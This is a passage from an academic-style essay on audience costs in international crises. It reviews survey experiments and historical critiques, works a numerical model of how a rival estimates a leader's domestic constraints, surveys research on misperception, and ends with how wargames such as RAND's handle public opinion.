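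Spending 4.5 is much better evidence. A leader who would otherwise retreat would never spend that much, because it is more than the island is worth to her. A leader who rates the island at 9 would otherwise have to fight for it, which would lose her 5, so she would gladly spend 4.5 to make Velmark leave. Velmark can conclude that anyone who spends that much means to fight.

The promise cost nothing when it worked, while the naval deployment cost nearly as much as a clash. Fearon therefore found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely than sinking costs does. In his models, leaders never bluff with either signal, so they fight if challenged. Many real moves combine the two signals. For example, a fleet burns fuel from the day it sails, and publicly recalling it looks like a retreat.

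### Whether voters punish empty threats

This argument assumes that voters mind empty threats. They might instead see one as a reasonable gamble, or even give the leader credit for trying. Past crises are a poor guide to how voters would react, because leaders avoid doing what they expect voters to punish.

Michael Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments to test whether the public penalises leaders who make threats and then back down. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) describes one that he ran on 1,127 American adults in 2004. Everyone read about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbour. Half read that the American president stayed out, and the other half that he threatened to act and then did nothing. The invader won in both versions. Among those who read about the empty threat, 49 per cent disapproved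 of the president's handling of the crisis, compared with 33 per cent of the rest, a penalty of about 16 percentage points (plus or minus six). In other experiments, Tomz found that the penalty grew when the president had escalated further before backing down.

But a penalty of this size may not force a president to carry out a threat, because going to war could also hurt him politically. Tomz had measured only the damage from backing down. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed this out and ran two large experiments that measured approval after every possible outcome, including war. If a war would lower the president's approval by 20 points and an empty threat would lower it by 16, concern for his approval gives him no reason to carry out the threat.

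Another difficulty is that voters may dislike the threat itself. Suppose 60 per cent approve of a president who stays out, 52 per cent approve of one who threatens force and then uses it, and 44 per cent approve of one who threatens force and does nothing. The gap between the first and last presidents is 16 points, the same as Tomz found, but only 8 of those points come from the broken threat. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, ran an experiment to separate the two reactions and concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how much people care about consistency. How much each reaction mattered also varied considerably with the kind of voters a leader depends on.

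By the time a president decides whether to fight, the public has already penalized him for sounding belligerent, so only the penalty for inconsistency gives him a reason to follow through. A rival's foreign ministry that read Tomz's result as a measure of how much a threat constrains a president would probably expect him to be less flexible than he is.

The remaining penalty may have more to do with competence than with honour. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) argued that the stories in earlier experiments had not separated these two reasons for disapproval, and found that perceived incompetence mattered more. In Tomz's story the president threatened the invader and the invader won anyway, so the president looked ineffective as well as unreliable. A president who dropped a threat and still got most of what he wanted might lose very little approval.

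Voters also accept excuses. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found that Americans were much more forgiving when a president said that new information had changed his mind. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf 2019) tested whether party loyalty would protect Donald Trump from punishment for an empty threat. The study, run during the 2016 presidential transition, found that Republicans and Democrats punished him about equally and treated Barack Obama in much the same way. But either president could reduce the damage by saying that backing down was in America's interest. If such an easy explanation helps, a rival should be wary of treating a threat as irreversible.

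Leaders can also promise publicly to stay out of a war. In an experiment reported in *Backing Out Or Backing In?* (Levy and colleagues, 2015), the president lost support for breaking this kind of promise too, though he lost more for abandoning a threat. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021. The president again lost support for abandoning a threat, but not for promising to stay out and then going in. On this evidence, Trump probably bound himself less by publicly ruling out strikes on Iran before the midterm elections of 2026 than he would have with an equally clear threat. He also told the Saudi crown prince privately that he would attack afterwards, but voters could not hold him to that until the press reported it.

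### Whether leaders expect to be punished

Audience costs can influence a crisis only if leaders expect them. In 2006, Tomz and three students interviewed members of Britain's House of Commons and gave 47 of them a story about a prime minister who either made an empty threat or stayed out. Of the 27 who read about the empty threat, 16 expected most British voters to disapprove, compared with 3 of the 20 who read that the prime minister stayed out. That is a gap of 44 percentage points, but with such a small sample the true gap could be anywhere from 19 to 66. The researchers had invited all 646 members, and those who agreed to talk were unusually interested in foreign affairs.

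The politicians' answers also don't show that they judged the size of the penalty correctly. They had to say what most voters would think, while the Americans in Tomz's earlier experiment gave only their own opinions. Since politicians often misread their voters, a prime minister might feel more bound by a threat than she is.

Tomz's team also asked whether a democratic leader or a dictator would be more likely to lose power after backing down. Of those asked, 46 per cent chose the democratic leader, 32 per cent chose the dictator and 22 per cent saw no difference. Those who chose the dictator pointed out that he cannot share the blame with anyone and may depend on looking strong. Several added that a dictator who loses power often dies, whereas a democratic leader can retire.

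### Public commitments in China

A dictator's public can punish him only if it finds out what happened. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argued that audience costs depend on a free press, because without one people cannot reliably learn whether their leader's foreign policy succeeded. A government that controls the news could make a public threat, quietly drop it and tell its people it had won.

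Chinese citizens nevertheless seem to notice some empty threats. In experiments by Weiss and Dafoe, people disapproved more of inaction after the government had explicitly threatened to use force. Vague threats raised approval even when nothing came of them, so a government could gain support by blustering. Promises of later success also made restraint more popular. A foreign embassy that took every angry statement from Beijing as a commitment would therefore overestimate how much the government had bound itself.

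Chinese leaders can also justify backing down. In *Can China Back Down?*, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston (2018) used a survey experiment about a dispute with Japan over islands in the East China Sea. They found that the government could soften public opposition to a retreat by appealing to China's peaceful character or to the economic damage of a war. But the survey doesn't show how crowds would react to a real retreat, and officials in Beijing may worry more about a few thousand people in the streets than about the average citizen.

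Jessica Chen Weiss has argued that the Chinese government uses the danger of nationalist protests to send signals to other countries. Such protests are risky for an authoritarian government because people demonstrating against a foreign country may turn on their own leaders, especially if those leaders then make concessions. Breaking up a patriotic march is also embarrassing, and it becomes harder as the crowd grows. When the government allows protests, it therefore makes a retreat more dangerous for itself in a way that foreign diplomats can see. It can also prevent protests to show that it wants room to compromise.

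The Chinese government handled protesters differently in two crises with the United States. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the government let students march on American diplomatic buildings. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and it kept protesters off the streets. Weiss read the first decision as a show of resolve and the second as a sign that Beijing wanted to settle the matter.

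Tolerating a protest has elements of both kinds of signal that Fearon distinguishes, sinking costs and tying hands. The government sinks a cost by running some risk as soon as the crowd gathers, and it ties its hands because the risk increases if it backs down. No official has to promise anything. The signal depends on foreigners believing that the protest could get out of control, and they may suspect that the police organised it.

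### What the historical record shows

Real crises offer much less support for the theory than surveys do. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any in which fear of punishment for an empty threat affected the outcome. This fear played a secondary part in a few cases where the public already wanted a hard line before the leader made a threat. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished its leader merely for failing to carry out a threat.

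Leaders seldom make the kind of threat that would bind them. Snyder and Borghard drew on an older study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who searched twentieth-century crises for threats that created a new commitment and found none. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", which left them free to decide later what they had meant. They could say that the other side's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that boycotting the Olympics had carried out the threat. During the Suez crisis, Anthony Eden could present his retreat as deference to Dwight Eisenhower. Fearon acknowledged in 1997 that leaders often make ambiguous threats and later back down, which his model does not predict.

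It is also hard to tell punishment for a broken promise from punishment for a bad result. A public that wants to keep an island will be angry at losing it whether or not the prime minister promised to keep it. Snyder and Borghard therefore thought that voters cared mainly about the policy itself and the country's honour, and little about the leader's inconsistency. This objection applies to audience costs in the narrow sense, but it gives no reason to doubt that a nationalist public can make retreat dangerous.

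Marc Trachtenberg (2012), in *Audience Costs*, examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found no evidence that the mechanism had mattered in them. One case is a speech that David Lloyd George, then Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, gave during the Agadir crisis of 1911, when Germany and France were in dispute over Morocco. The speech influenced how the crisis ended. Trachtenberg concluded that British leaders wanted Germany to know they would fight if it asked for too much, and were not trying to make retreat impossible at home, although the speech looks at first like a perfect example of tying hands. He also found that American officials had little interest in making threats during the Berlin Blockade of 1948.

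Fearon's model also faces a statistical objection. The model implies that democracies make more credible threats, and several studies had seemed to confirm this. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012) argued that the datasets behind those studies were unsuitable for testing the claim. Using a new dataset of actual military threats and their outcomes, they found no relationship between a country's type of government and the success of its threats.

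Defenders of the theory reply that the record contains few punishments because leaders avoid threats they can't carry out, a point Schultz made in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001). Suppose 20 leaders would each lose 15 points of approval for an empty threat and another 20 would each lose only 1 point. If only the second group bluffs, a historian will find an average penalty of 1 point, although the average for all 40 would be 8. Finding few punished leaders is therefore weak evidence against audience costs.

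Selection can also distort the success rates Downes and Sechser compared. Fearon made a related argument in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, also from 1994. A challenger who presses on when the defender obviously cares a great deal about the outcome is likely to be unusually determined, so threats by such defenders may fail often in the crises we observe. If most countries already expect a democracy to mean what it says, the few that wait for an explicit threat may be those that would not yield to any threat. Democratic threats could then fail as often as others even if they were more credible.

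The reply is much less convincing against Trachtenberg. If leaders avoid empty threats because they fear the voters, or make clear threats to bind themselves, they should sometimes discuss this in private. Some may prefer not to put electoral worries on paper, but Johnson's advisers discussed in 1965 how casualties might affect support for the war in Vietnam. Schultz himself had recommended looking for the mechanism in detailed histories, and the historians who did so found little. Snyder and Borghard also offered a simpler explanation for the shortage of bluffs, which is that bluffing is usually bad policy and a sensible leader would avoid it whatever the voters thought.

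Selection also doesn't explain why committing threats are so rare. A leader who intends to fight has little to fear from voters who punish empty threats, and a clear threat should help her by showing that she is serious. Snyder and Diesing found that leaders who issued unambiguous ultimatums almost always meant to fight. This agrees with Fearon's claim that clear public threats tend to be honest, but gives little support to Schelling's idea that a leader can create a commitment by making a speech. If Carra's prime minister had promised never to give up the island, Velmark's cabinet would have been right to take her seriously, mainly because leaders who talk like that have usually already decided to fight.

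## How observers estimate a rival's constraints, and why they err

Suppose Carra's prime minister has promised on television never to give up an island, and Velmark's marines have landed there anyway. Velmark's cabinet must decide whether to keep them there. It knows that Carra's voters might punish the prime minister for breaking her word and that many of them dislike the idea of a war, but it can only guess how much either matters to her.

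### A worked model

Let w be the value the prime minister places on fighting, compared with quietly giving up the island, before she considers public opinion. Velmark's cabinet knows only that w lies between −10 and 0, with every value equally likely. Public opposition to war lowers the value of fighting by r, to w − r. Breaking her promise would bring an audience cost of a, so backing down is worth −a. She fights if w − r > −a, or equivalently if w > −(a − r). The values of w that meet this condition cover a − r of the range's 10 units, so she fights with probability (a − r)/10.

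If the marines stay, Velmark gains 4 when she backs down and loses 6 when she fights. If they leave, it gets 0. If the probability of a fight is p, keeping them there is worth 4(1 − p) − 6p, or 4 − 10p, so Velmark should keep them there only if p is below 0.4.

Suppose a is 7 and r is 1. The true risk is 0.6, and staying is worth −2.0 on average. But Velmark's cabinet has seen the marches against war and thinks r is 4, so it estimates the risk at 0.3, expects to gain 1.0 on average by staying, and keeps the marines where they are.

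If the promise were vaguer, so that a was only 4 while r was still 1, the true risk would be 0.3 and staying would be worth +1.0. But if the cabinet thought a was 7, it would put the risk at 0.6 and withdraw, giving up an expected gain of 1.0.

The prime minister's decision depends only on the difference between a and r, so a cabinet that overestimates both by 3 still gets the risk exactly right. An observer who exaggerates the power of public opinion in general may therefore predict a rival well, so a correct prediction is weak evidence that the observer understood the rival's politics.

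A cabinet can also err by being too confident. If it thinks r could be either 1 or 4, it should stay only if its average estimate is above 3, which requires being more than two-thirds sure that r is 4. Ministers who think 4 is somewhat more likely, but treat it as certain, will stay when they should leave.

The prime minister may in turn be wrong about what Velmark believes. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) formally modeled three problems that can lead to conflict: uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do, poor observation of its actions, and uncertainty about what it believes. If the prime minister assumes Velmark knows that r is only 1, she will see no reason to correct Velmark's estimate. Jervis thought such assumptions were common. He proposed that people who aren't hiding their intentions tend to believe others see those intentions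 accurately.

### Unity and influence

Jervis proposed that other governments look more united than they are because officials know their own government's quarrels at first hand but usually see only the finished policy of another state. They then look for a rational plan behind that policy, although they know that no such plan would explain their own policies. Jervis also cited a study of the US House of Representatives in which members of each party tended to see the other party as more disciplined, so distance isn't the whole reason.

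None of these examples concerns voters. If the error extends to them, Velmark will overlook the prime minister's antiwar critics, underrate r and be too cautious. But it will also overlook the opposition politicians waiting to attack her for a retreat, and so underrate a. The proposal predicts excessive caution only if outsiders miss more of the antiwar critics than of the politicians who would attack a retreat.

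Diplomats can introduce a different error, because they hear about a country mainly from its foreign ministry. In 1918 the Allied governments wrongly believed that Japan was ready to intervene in Siberia without American consent, according to Jervis partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly with the Japanese foreign minister, Motono, who belonged to the minority that favoured doing so. Governments that asked German diplomats about Nazi policy also got misleading answers, since these officials generally didn't know Hitler's plans or didn't sympathise with them. An embassy's impression of public opinion probably depends just as much on whom its staff talk to. If Velmark's ambassador knows mainly professors and newspaper editors in Carra's capital, he may get an exaggerated impression of the marches.

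Jervis also thought that governments overrate their own influence when a rival does what they want. After the Russian Revolution, American representatives protested to the Bolshevik government about several of its actions, and when it changed its position they gave themselves most of the credit. But when a rival does something unwelcome, governments tend to blame its motives or internal politics and forget that it may be reacting to their own actions.

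Both habits would make Velmark too bold. If it broadcasts appeals for peace to Carra's voters and the marches then grow, the cabinet may conclude that it can raise r whenever it likes. If nationalists fill the streets after the landing, ministers may blame an old hatred of Velmark and fail to see that their own marines have made it harder for the prime minister to retreat.

An experiment by Kai Quek and his co-authors, run in China during the trade war with the United States, suggests that a government's words can affect a rival's public in ways the government may not expect. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, certain ways of describing a compromise as a win reduced the public disapproval the Chinese government faced for easing the conflict. But when the American government used the same descriptions, it could undermine the Chinese government's efforts to do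 this, even if the United States was the one backing down. Similarly, if Velmark's ministers told their own voters that they had humiliated Carra, they might make it harder for the prime minister to withdraw her ships.

### Friendly peoples and gullible crowds

The American psychologist Ralph White used the term "black-top image" for a picture of the enemy in which the leaders are wicked and the ordinary people are friendly, or at worst misled. In *Nobody Wanted War* (1968), he argued that this image and a habit of overestimating how much foreigners like one's own country had helped to mislead Americans about Vietnam.

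Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American psychologist who spoke Russian, found something similar when he travelled in the Soviet Union in 1960 and talked to people there. As he reported in *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961), they thought that the American government deceived and exploited its people, and that most Americans didn't really support it. Many Americans thought the same about the Soviet Union.

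This work directly concerns beliefs about a rival's public, but it relies on conversations and cases, so it can't show how common the error is. It seems to predict that the observer will be bold, since a friendly people would not want to fight (which makes r large) and would not mind a retreat (which makes a small). But the observer also sees the rival's leaders as ruthless, and an observer who thinks those leaders can ignore their people should put both r and a close to zero. The prediction holds only if the observer also believes that ordinary people can constrain their leaders, for instance by voting, deserting or rebelling. American officials who expected Cubans to turn against Fidel Castro in April 1961 made that assumption.

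A second line of research concerns how easily people think others are swayed. In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, the sociologist W. Phillips Davison (1983) argued that people expect media messages to influence others more than themselves. He began with a story from the Second World War, in which Japanese aircraft dropped leaflets on a unit of black American soldiers with white officers on Iwo Jima. The leaflets told the soldiers that this was a white man's war and that they should give up or desert. The officers withdrew the unit the next day. Davison had seen no evidence that the leaflets affected the soldiers, but they had apparently affected the officers, who feared what the soldiers might do.

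Many later experiments and surveys found the same tendency. Bryant Paul, Michael Salwen and Michel Dupagne (2000) combined 32 studies and found an average effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.50, where zero would mean people thought themselves and others equally easy to influence. A larger analysis by Ye Sun, Zhongdang Pan and Lijiang Shen (2008) found a smaller but still substantial effect of about 0.31. These figures measure only the gap between people's estimates for themselves and for others, so people may be right about others and too confident about themselves.

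Most of this research concerns domestic advertising, television violence and political campaigns, so applying it to a foreign public is an inference. The likely mistake depends on what the rival's media show. If Carra's television channels show grieving parents every night, Velmark may think the coverage has turned voters against war and overrate r. If the channels show flags and old maps, Velmark may overrate a. Velmark's ministers could watch the same programmes without changing their own minds and still assume that people in Carra had changed theirs.

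### Mirror-imaging and stereotypes

Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival thinks or works as the observer does. Abbe (2026) warns American officials against it in a monograph on judging China and argues that they need to know more about how culture affects perception and judgment in China.

Personal experience can have the same effect. Jervis suggested that people understand foreign politics partly through their own political system, and he quoted George Kennan's view that Allied statesmen in the First World War could not imagine the passions of the Russian civil war. Joseph Kennedy, the American ambassador in London before the Second World War, had chaired the commission that regulates the stock market, and he attributed Nazi aggression to the weakness of the German economy. In one experiment, executives from sales, accounting and production read the same facts about a company and said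 what would be best for the whole company. Their answers heavily reflected their own departments. A minister who has spent decades winning elections may likewise expect every foreign leader to worry about votes.

A democratic minister who mirror-images a dictator will tend to overrate both r and a, while a dictator who mirror-images a democracy will tend to underrate both. Since the decision depends on the difference between r and a, mirror-imaging alone does not make either of them bold or cautious. The dictator becomes too bold if he mainly overlooks the binding effect, perhaps because nobody has ever publicly confronted him about a broken promise.

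Some psychologists think, however, that we attribute our own views to people who seem similar to us and rely on stereotypes for everyone else. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer, Busby and colleagues tested this idea on American foreign-policy professionals. Between 2004 and 2024 they asked 4,852 officials, experts and other professionals what share of Americans held various opinions, and compared the guesses with surveys of 13,687 members of the public.

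Professionals' guesses about public opinion had almost no relation to the true figures across 24 questions, with a correlation of 0.06. They consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. Even those who favoured an active foreign policy underestimated how many voters agreed with them, so they weren't simply assuming that everyone thought as they did.

Part of the study tested how well the professionals understood changes in opinion. Participants read about an invasion in Africa and were told that NATO either supported or opposed American military action against the invader. NATO's backing raised public support for the action by 19 percentage points, but the professionals' guesses about that support rose by only 4. This is close to a direct measure of how far they misjudged allies' influence on voters. They were guessing about their own country, after careers spent reading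 American news, so there is little reason to expect their guesses about voters in Carra to be better.

Even a foreign embassy with perfect polls could misjudge how far public opinion constrains a president, because the president may misread that opinion. A president who thought NATO's support was worth only 4 points with the public would give it less weight than the embassy expected.

Stereotypes can also bias estimates in either direction. An observer who thinks of democratic voters as soft and afraid of casualties will overestimate r, while one who thinks of a foreign nation as proud and vengeful will overestimate a.

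### Wishful thinking

Velmark wants the island, so its ministers may expect the marchers to win because they hope they will. That would make them overestimate r and stay when they should leave. But Jervis doubted that wishful thinking was as common as people supposed, since hopes and expectations often coincide. He cited the Vietnam War as a case where they differed. American officials wanted to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, but they read ambiguous evidence as showing that it wasn't.

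Jervis noticed that people's beliefs often fit together more conveniently than the facts require. In the winter of 1939 the Soviet Union wanted a military base on Finnish territory. Finns who thought that agreeing would be disastrous also thought the Soviet Union would drop the demand if Finland stood firm. Those who thought that agreeing would do little harm expected the Soviet Union to fight if Finland refused. The harm from giving up a base has no obvious connection to whether the Soviet Union was bluffing, so at least some of these people had probably adjusted one belief to suit the other. This made the decision easier, because they didn't have to weigh a disaster against a war. But the Finns who wanted to concede were probably right on both points, so convenient beliefs can be true.

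Fear may influence observers more than hope does. Jervis thought that governments more often imagine hostile plans than overlook them. Some officials see suspicion as their job, and expecting the worst often feels safe. Surveys in the Indo-Pacific have found that people who dislike China tend to rate its resolve higher than people who feel friendly towards it do. An observer who fears Carra might therefore assume that its prime minister cares little about antiwar voters, and so underrate r.

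Neither the Finnish case nor the surveys measured how people estimate public pressure on a foreign leader. Wishful thinking remains a plausible explanation for Velmark's mistake, but a minister's hopes are hard to use as evidence for it unless he would have read the same marches differently if he had wanted Carra to stand firm.

### Visible dissent and convenient claims

Foreign observers can see much of the disagreement within a democracy. Suppose Carra is a democracy and Velmark censors its press. Carra's newspapers print opposition speeches and officials' leaked doubts, and television crews film its marches, while observers in Carra see much less of the disagreement in Velmark. This difference should lead observers to overestimate how much public opinion restrains governments in open societies and underestimate how much it restrains those in closed ones.

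Observers overestimate how far public opinion constrains a leader when they treat a common event as strong evidence. Suppose people march against war in nine out of ten crises in which a democratic leader gives way, and in eight out of ten in which she fights. If an observer starts with even odds that she will give way, seeing a march should raise that estimate only to about 53 per cent, or 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8).

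Jervis described a military version of this problem. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway but expected them to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. They took the early part of the route as confirmation, although it was equally consistent with an invasion of Norway, which is what happened. Velmark's cabinet can likewise read each new march as confirming its theory, even though a prime minister who intended to fight would face marches too.

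But open debate can also help observers. Schultz argued that opposition parties have reason to support a government's threat when fighting would be popular and to criticise it when fighting would not, so a foreign government can learn a good deal from what they do. He found that states were less likely to resist challenges from democracies, as we would expect if they can tell which threats are serious. Downes and Sechser later found no such advantage, so it is still uncertain how well foreign governments use this information. Even so, a speech by the leader of Carra's main opposition party promising to support the prime minister would be more informative than a march by people who have always opposed her.

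Observers may also learn from how a leader treats opponents at home. In 1981 Ronald Reagan dismissed striking air traffic controllers. An aide to House Speaker Tip O'Neill later reported that Soviet officials whom O'Neill met in Moscow were impressed. The dismissals showed that Reagan would stand up to a union, but most Americans supported them, so they did not show whether he would defy voters.

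Leaders' own statements about their constraints are unreliable because leaders have reasons to exaggerate. Carra's prime minister wants Velmark to believe that a is high and r is low. If an ally later asks her to send troops to a distant war, she will want it to believe that her voters could never accept the casualties. An observer who believes such claims will be too cautious when they concern the binding effect and too bold when they concern the restraining effect. Khrushchev's pledge on Berlin is an example of a claim about the binding effect.

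Even if Velmark discounts these claims and has no bias, it can still misjudge a leader. Suppose every leader says that her voters would punish a retreat severely, but this is true of only one in four. For her a is 7, for the others it is 4, and r is always 1. Since they all make the claim, Velmark learns nothing from it and has to use the average value of a, 4.75. The risk of a fight is then 0.375, staying is worth 0.25, and Velmark rightly stays. But in one crisis out of four it faces the leader who is telling the truth, and staying is worth −2.0.

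### Where the predictions conflict

Some of these explanations predict opposite errors, so they can't all apply to the same observer. Velmark would underrate the marchers if it saw Carra as a single, disciplined opponent, but overrate them if it were too impressed by visible dissent. One government may make both errors, for example when its military planners study Carra's fleet while its embassy's press officer reads Carra's newspapers. The outcome then depends on whose report reaches the cabinet.

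The disagreement is different when Velmark is a democracy and Carra a dictatorship. Mirror-imaging would lead Velmark's ministers to imagine a dictator who worries about elections of some kind, and White's picture of a friendly people under hostile leaders may also lead them to overrate r. But censorship hides most dissent in Carra, and a general fear of Carra would lead them to imagine a leader who ignores any dissent.

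A historian can choose from so many biases that almost any mistake can be explained after the event, so these ideas are more useful for predicting how errors should vary. If visible dissent is the main problem, observers from any kind of government should overrate the restraining effect of public opinion much more often when the rival is an open society than when it is a closed one. If mirror-imaging matters more, the error should also depend on the observer's own political system. Neither idea implies that rivals in general will overrate each other's sensitivity to opinion.

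### Studies of observers

Experiments can test some of these judgments by changing one detail at a time in what observers are told. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019) described countries in disputes, varied their features at random and measured how each feature affected judgments of resolve. Ordinary Americans relied heavily on military capabilities, the stakes, and the country's signals and past behavior, and they thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies. A group of elite decision-makers agreed about democracies and interpreted costly signals in much the same way.

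This fits poorly with the theory that democratic leaders gain credibility from voters who punish broken promises. In the worked model's terms, observers seem to think that a − r is smaller in a democracy, perhaps because they pay more attention to voters who dislike war than to voters who dislike retreat. But the experiment measured judgments of resolve, not the reasons for them. People may think instead that democracies care more about soldiers' lives or take longer to decide.

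It is also unclear whether these observers were wrong. If democracies' threats really succeed no more often than other states' threats, democratic leaders may be no more committed to carrying them out than other leaders are. Or they may be more committed, but the governments they threaten don't believe it.

In *Democratic Reputations in Crises and War*, Renshon, Yarhi-Milo and Kertzer (2023) surveyed members of the Israeli Knesset and six national samples in four democracies. Respondents thought considerably better of democracies in war than in crises. A government with the same view might expect Carra to give way in a crisis but to be a formidable enemy in a war. That is dangerous because it encourages the government to challenge a country it would not want to fight. But all these respondents lived in democracies, and leaders in Moscow or Beijing may view democracies differently.

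In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), the same three political scientists examined how leaders interpret promises and military moves. Members of the Knesset thought a country was more resolved when it used either kind of signal. They differed in how much they believed the signals, and their general attitudes to foreign policy explained these differences better than their military or political experience. The prime minister's television promise could therefore persuade one minister in Velmark but not another, even if both attended the same briefings.

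In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo used government archives to compare how leaders and intelligence services judged an adversary. Her cases include British judgments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American judgments of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan administrations. She found that leaders gave great weight to vivid personal impressions, especially from meetings with the other side's leaders, and to information that fitted their existing beliefs. Intelligence services paid more attention to military capabilities, which they were organised to track.

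Yarhi-Milo studied judgments of an adversary's long-term intentions, so her findings apply to public opinion only by extension. They suggest that leaders and intelligence services would misjudge it in different ways. A leader who trusts what he hears in meetings can be misled by a rival's convenient claims about her voters. An intelligence service that mainly counts ships may report little about voters, and a warning from its one specialist on Carra's elections could easily be overlooked among estimates of the fleet.

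Discussion within a group may not correct these errors. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes, 2025) compared groups with individuals judging an adversary's resolve. Groups began with significantly higher estimates and revised them less when they received new information. If this applies to cabinets, Velmark's cabinet would start out more cautious than its members would be on their own. But if it wrongly decided that the marches would restrain the prime minister, it would be slower to notice the mistake.

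Jervis suspected that information is easier to explain away when it arrives in small pieces. A cabinet that hears about a nationalist rally on Monday, a newspaper editorial on Wednesday and an opposition speech on Friday may dismiss each one, although all three together would have worried it. He recommended that governments decide in advance what evidence would count against their beliefs and give someone the job of arguing for an unpopular view, preferably a person who really holds it. He thought the attack on Pearl Harbor might have been less of a surprise if someone in 1941 had had the task of showing that Japan would carry it out. He admitted that these measures would use up staff and create more quarrels inside the government.

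### Seeing the crisis from the other side

Observers are often advised to imagine themselves in the rival's position. Jervis thought every government should have an office to reconstruct how its opponents see the world. He pointed out that in 1950 American leaders didn't grasp that China feared an attack if the United States conquered North Korea. They had no plan to attack China and thought everyone knew it.

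*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) tested the advice to take a rival's perspective on members of the public in China and the United States. A security dilemma arises when each side arms or acts to protect itself and fails to see that the other side feels threatened. The experiment found signs of this kind of thinking in both countries, more strongly among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but often led them to favour escalation.

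In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) explains that the effect depended on what people already believed about the adversary. If a minister in Velmark thinks Carra's prime minister is an aggressor, imagining her thoughts may only make that picture more vivid. Abbe likewise warns that relying on empathy to cure misperception is risky. The experiment in China and the United States didn't ask anyone to judge how far voters constrained the other government, so it bears only indirectly on that question. The minister might picture a frightened politician watching the polls, or a proud one with nationalists behind her, and he could decide to stay or leave depending on which came to mind.

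People may also try to see another point of view and still get it wrong. Landau-Wells divided 839 Americans into two groups. One group rated how far climate change or illegal immigration threatened them in nine ways, such as physical harm or loss of money. The other group guessed how people who worried about the issue would answer. Guessers who also thought the issue was dangerous did better than chance. Those who didn't gave plausible answers less often than random guessing would, but their wrong answers were closer than random ones, which suggests they had tried.

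Sharing the belief that the issue was dangerous explained accuracy better than sharing a party or an ideology. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions made no significant difference. Participants in this study were guessing the fears of fellow citizens, and nobody was trying to deceive anyone. The ministers in Velmark have a harder task. If they see the island as a few rocks with a useful harbour, they will probably misunderstand why anyone in Carra would vote against a prime minister for losing it.

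## How wargames represent public opinion

Cabinets seldom write down how much they think voters constrain a foreign leader. The organisers of a politico-military game can require players to record that judgement during the simulated crisis. But they also have to invent the public the players are judging, because no real public votes or marches in a game.

### One turn of a game

Suppose researchers play out the dispute between Velmark and Carra. Five people on the Blue team act as Velmark's cabinet, five on the Red team act as Carra's, and three umpires form Control. On the first morning Blue lands its marines and broadcasts an appeal for peace to Carra's voters. Red keeps its patrol in place and has its prime minister promise on television never to give up the island. Both teams send their moves to Control in writing.

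Over lunch the umpires decide what happens next, including how voters and allies react. They have no poll to consult. One of them remembers the marches against the Iraq war and suggests a huge demonstration in Carra's capital, while another thinks the landing would unite the country. They compromise on a report that opinion in Carra is divided and that its allies are urging restraint. Both teams read the report after lunch.

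Blue now has to work out whether the prime minister has enough public support to fight. It needs evidence about Carra, but the report only shows what three umpires could agree on. Red reads the same report and has to decide how much to care about public opinion. A real prime minister who ignored her voters might lose her job, but the Red players risk little by ignoring them unless Control imposes a penalty, such as bringing down their government.

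Blue's estimate of Carra is therefore partly an estimate of what Control will allow. Suppose a real parliament would remove the prime minister in four out of ten crises like this one, but the umpires want the game to last until Friday and won't allow her removal before then. A Blue player who puts the chance at 40 per cent is right about Carra but will be wrong about the game. Another player who guesses what the umpires want could correctly put the chance at zero without knowing anything about Carra.

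### What RAND's designers concluded

Averch and Lavin faced this problem in three games that RAND ran about imaginary European crises set in the late 1960s. Their 1964 memorandum is mainly about method, and in it they are unusually frank about what went wrong. The first game took two afternoons, and the teams explained their plans in front of each other, which spoiled the secrecy of the next round. In the second, the teams worked in separate rooms for five mornings. In the third, Blue and Red met on alternate mornings over two weeks, so each could respond to what the other had done. The designers also split Blue into political and military sections.

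In all three games the umpires, called Control, played every country that had no team. Control decided what East Germany or Bulgaria would do while knowing the plans of both sides, which no real government would. Averch and Lavin thought Control could reasonably describe an important third country only as silent or as wavering, but the teams read meaning into both. In the third game Blue got no reply from one such country, Red learned that it was wavering, and both adjusted their plans. Control then steered the country so that the game could continue, which made both teams' conclusions wrong. The teams had misjudged the umpires, so it would be a mistake to count these errors as misperceptions of a foreign government.

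They also wrote that domestic and world opinion often matter a great deal in real crises but are "impossible to simulate adequately". They advised Control to report that opinion was divided or that other countries were waiting to see what happened. They acknowledged that their games suppressed the influence opinion would have in a real crisis.

This advice makes sense for running a game, because umpires who announced furious opposition to a war would nearly be deciding the outcome. But it makes the game records poor evidence about public opinion. If Control always says that opinion is divided, Blue gets the same report whether the restraining effect on Red is 1 or 4, so it can't use the report to correct a bad estimate. Players who never mention voters may have noticed that public opinion doesn't affect the game.

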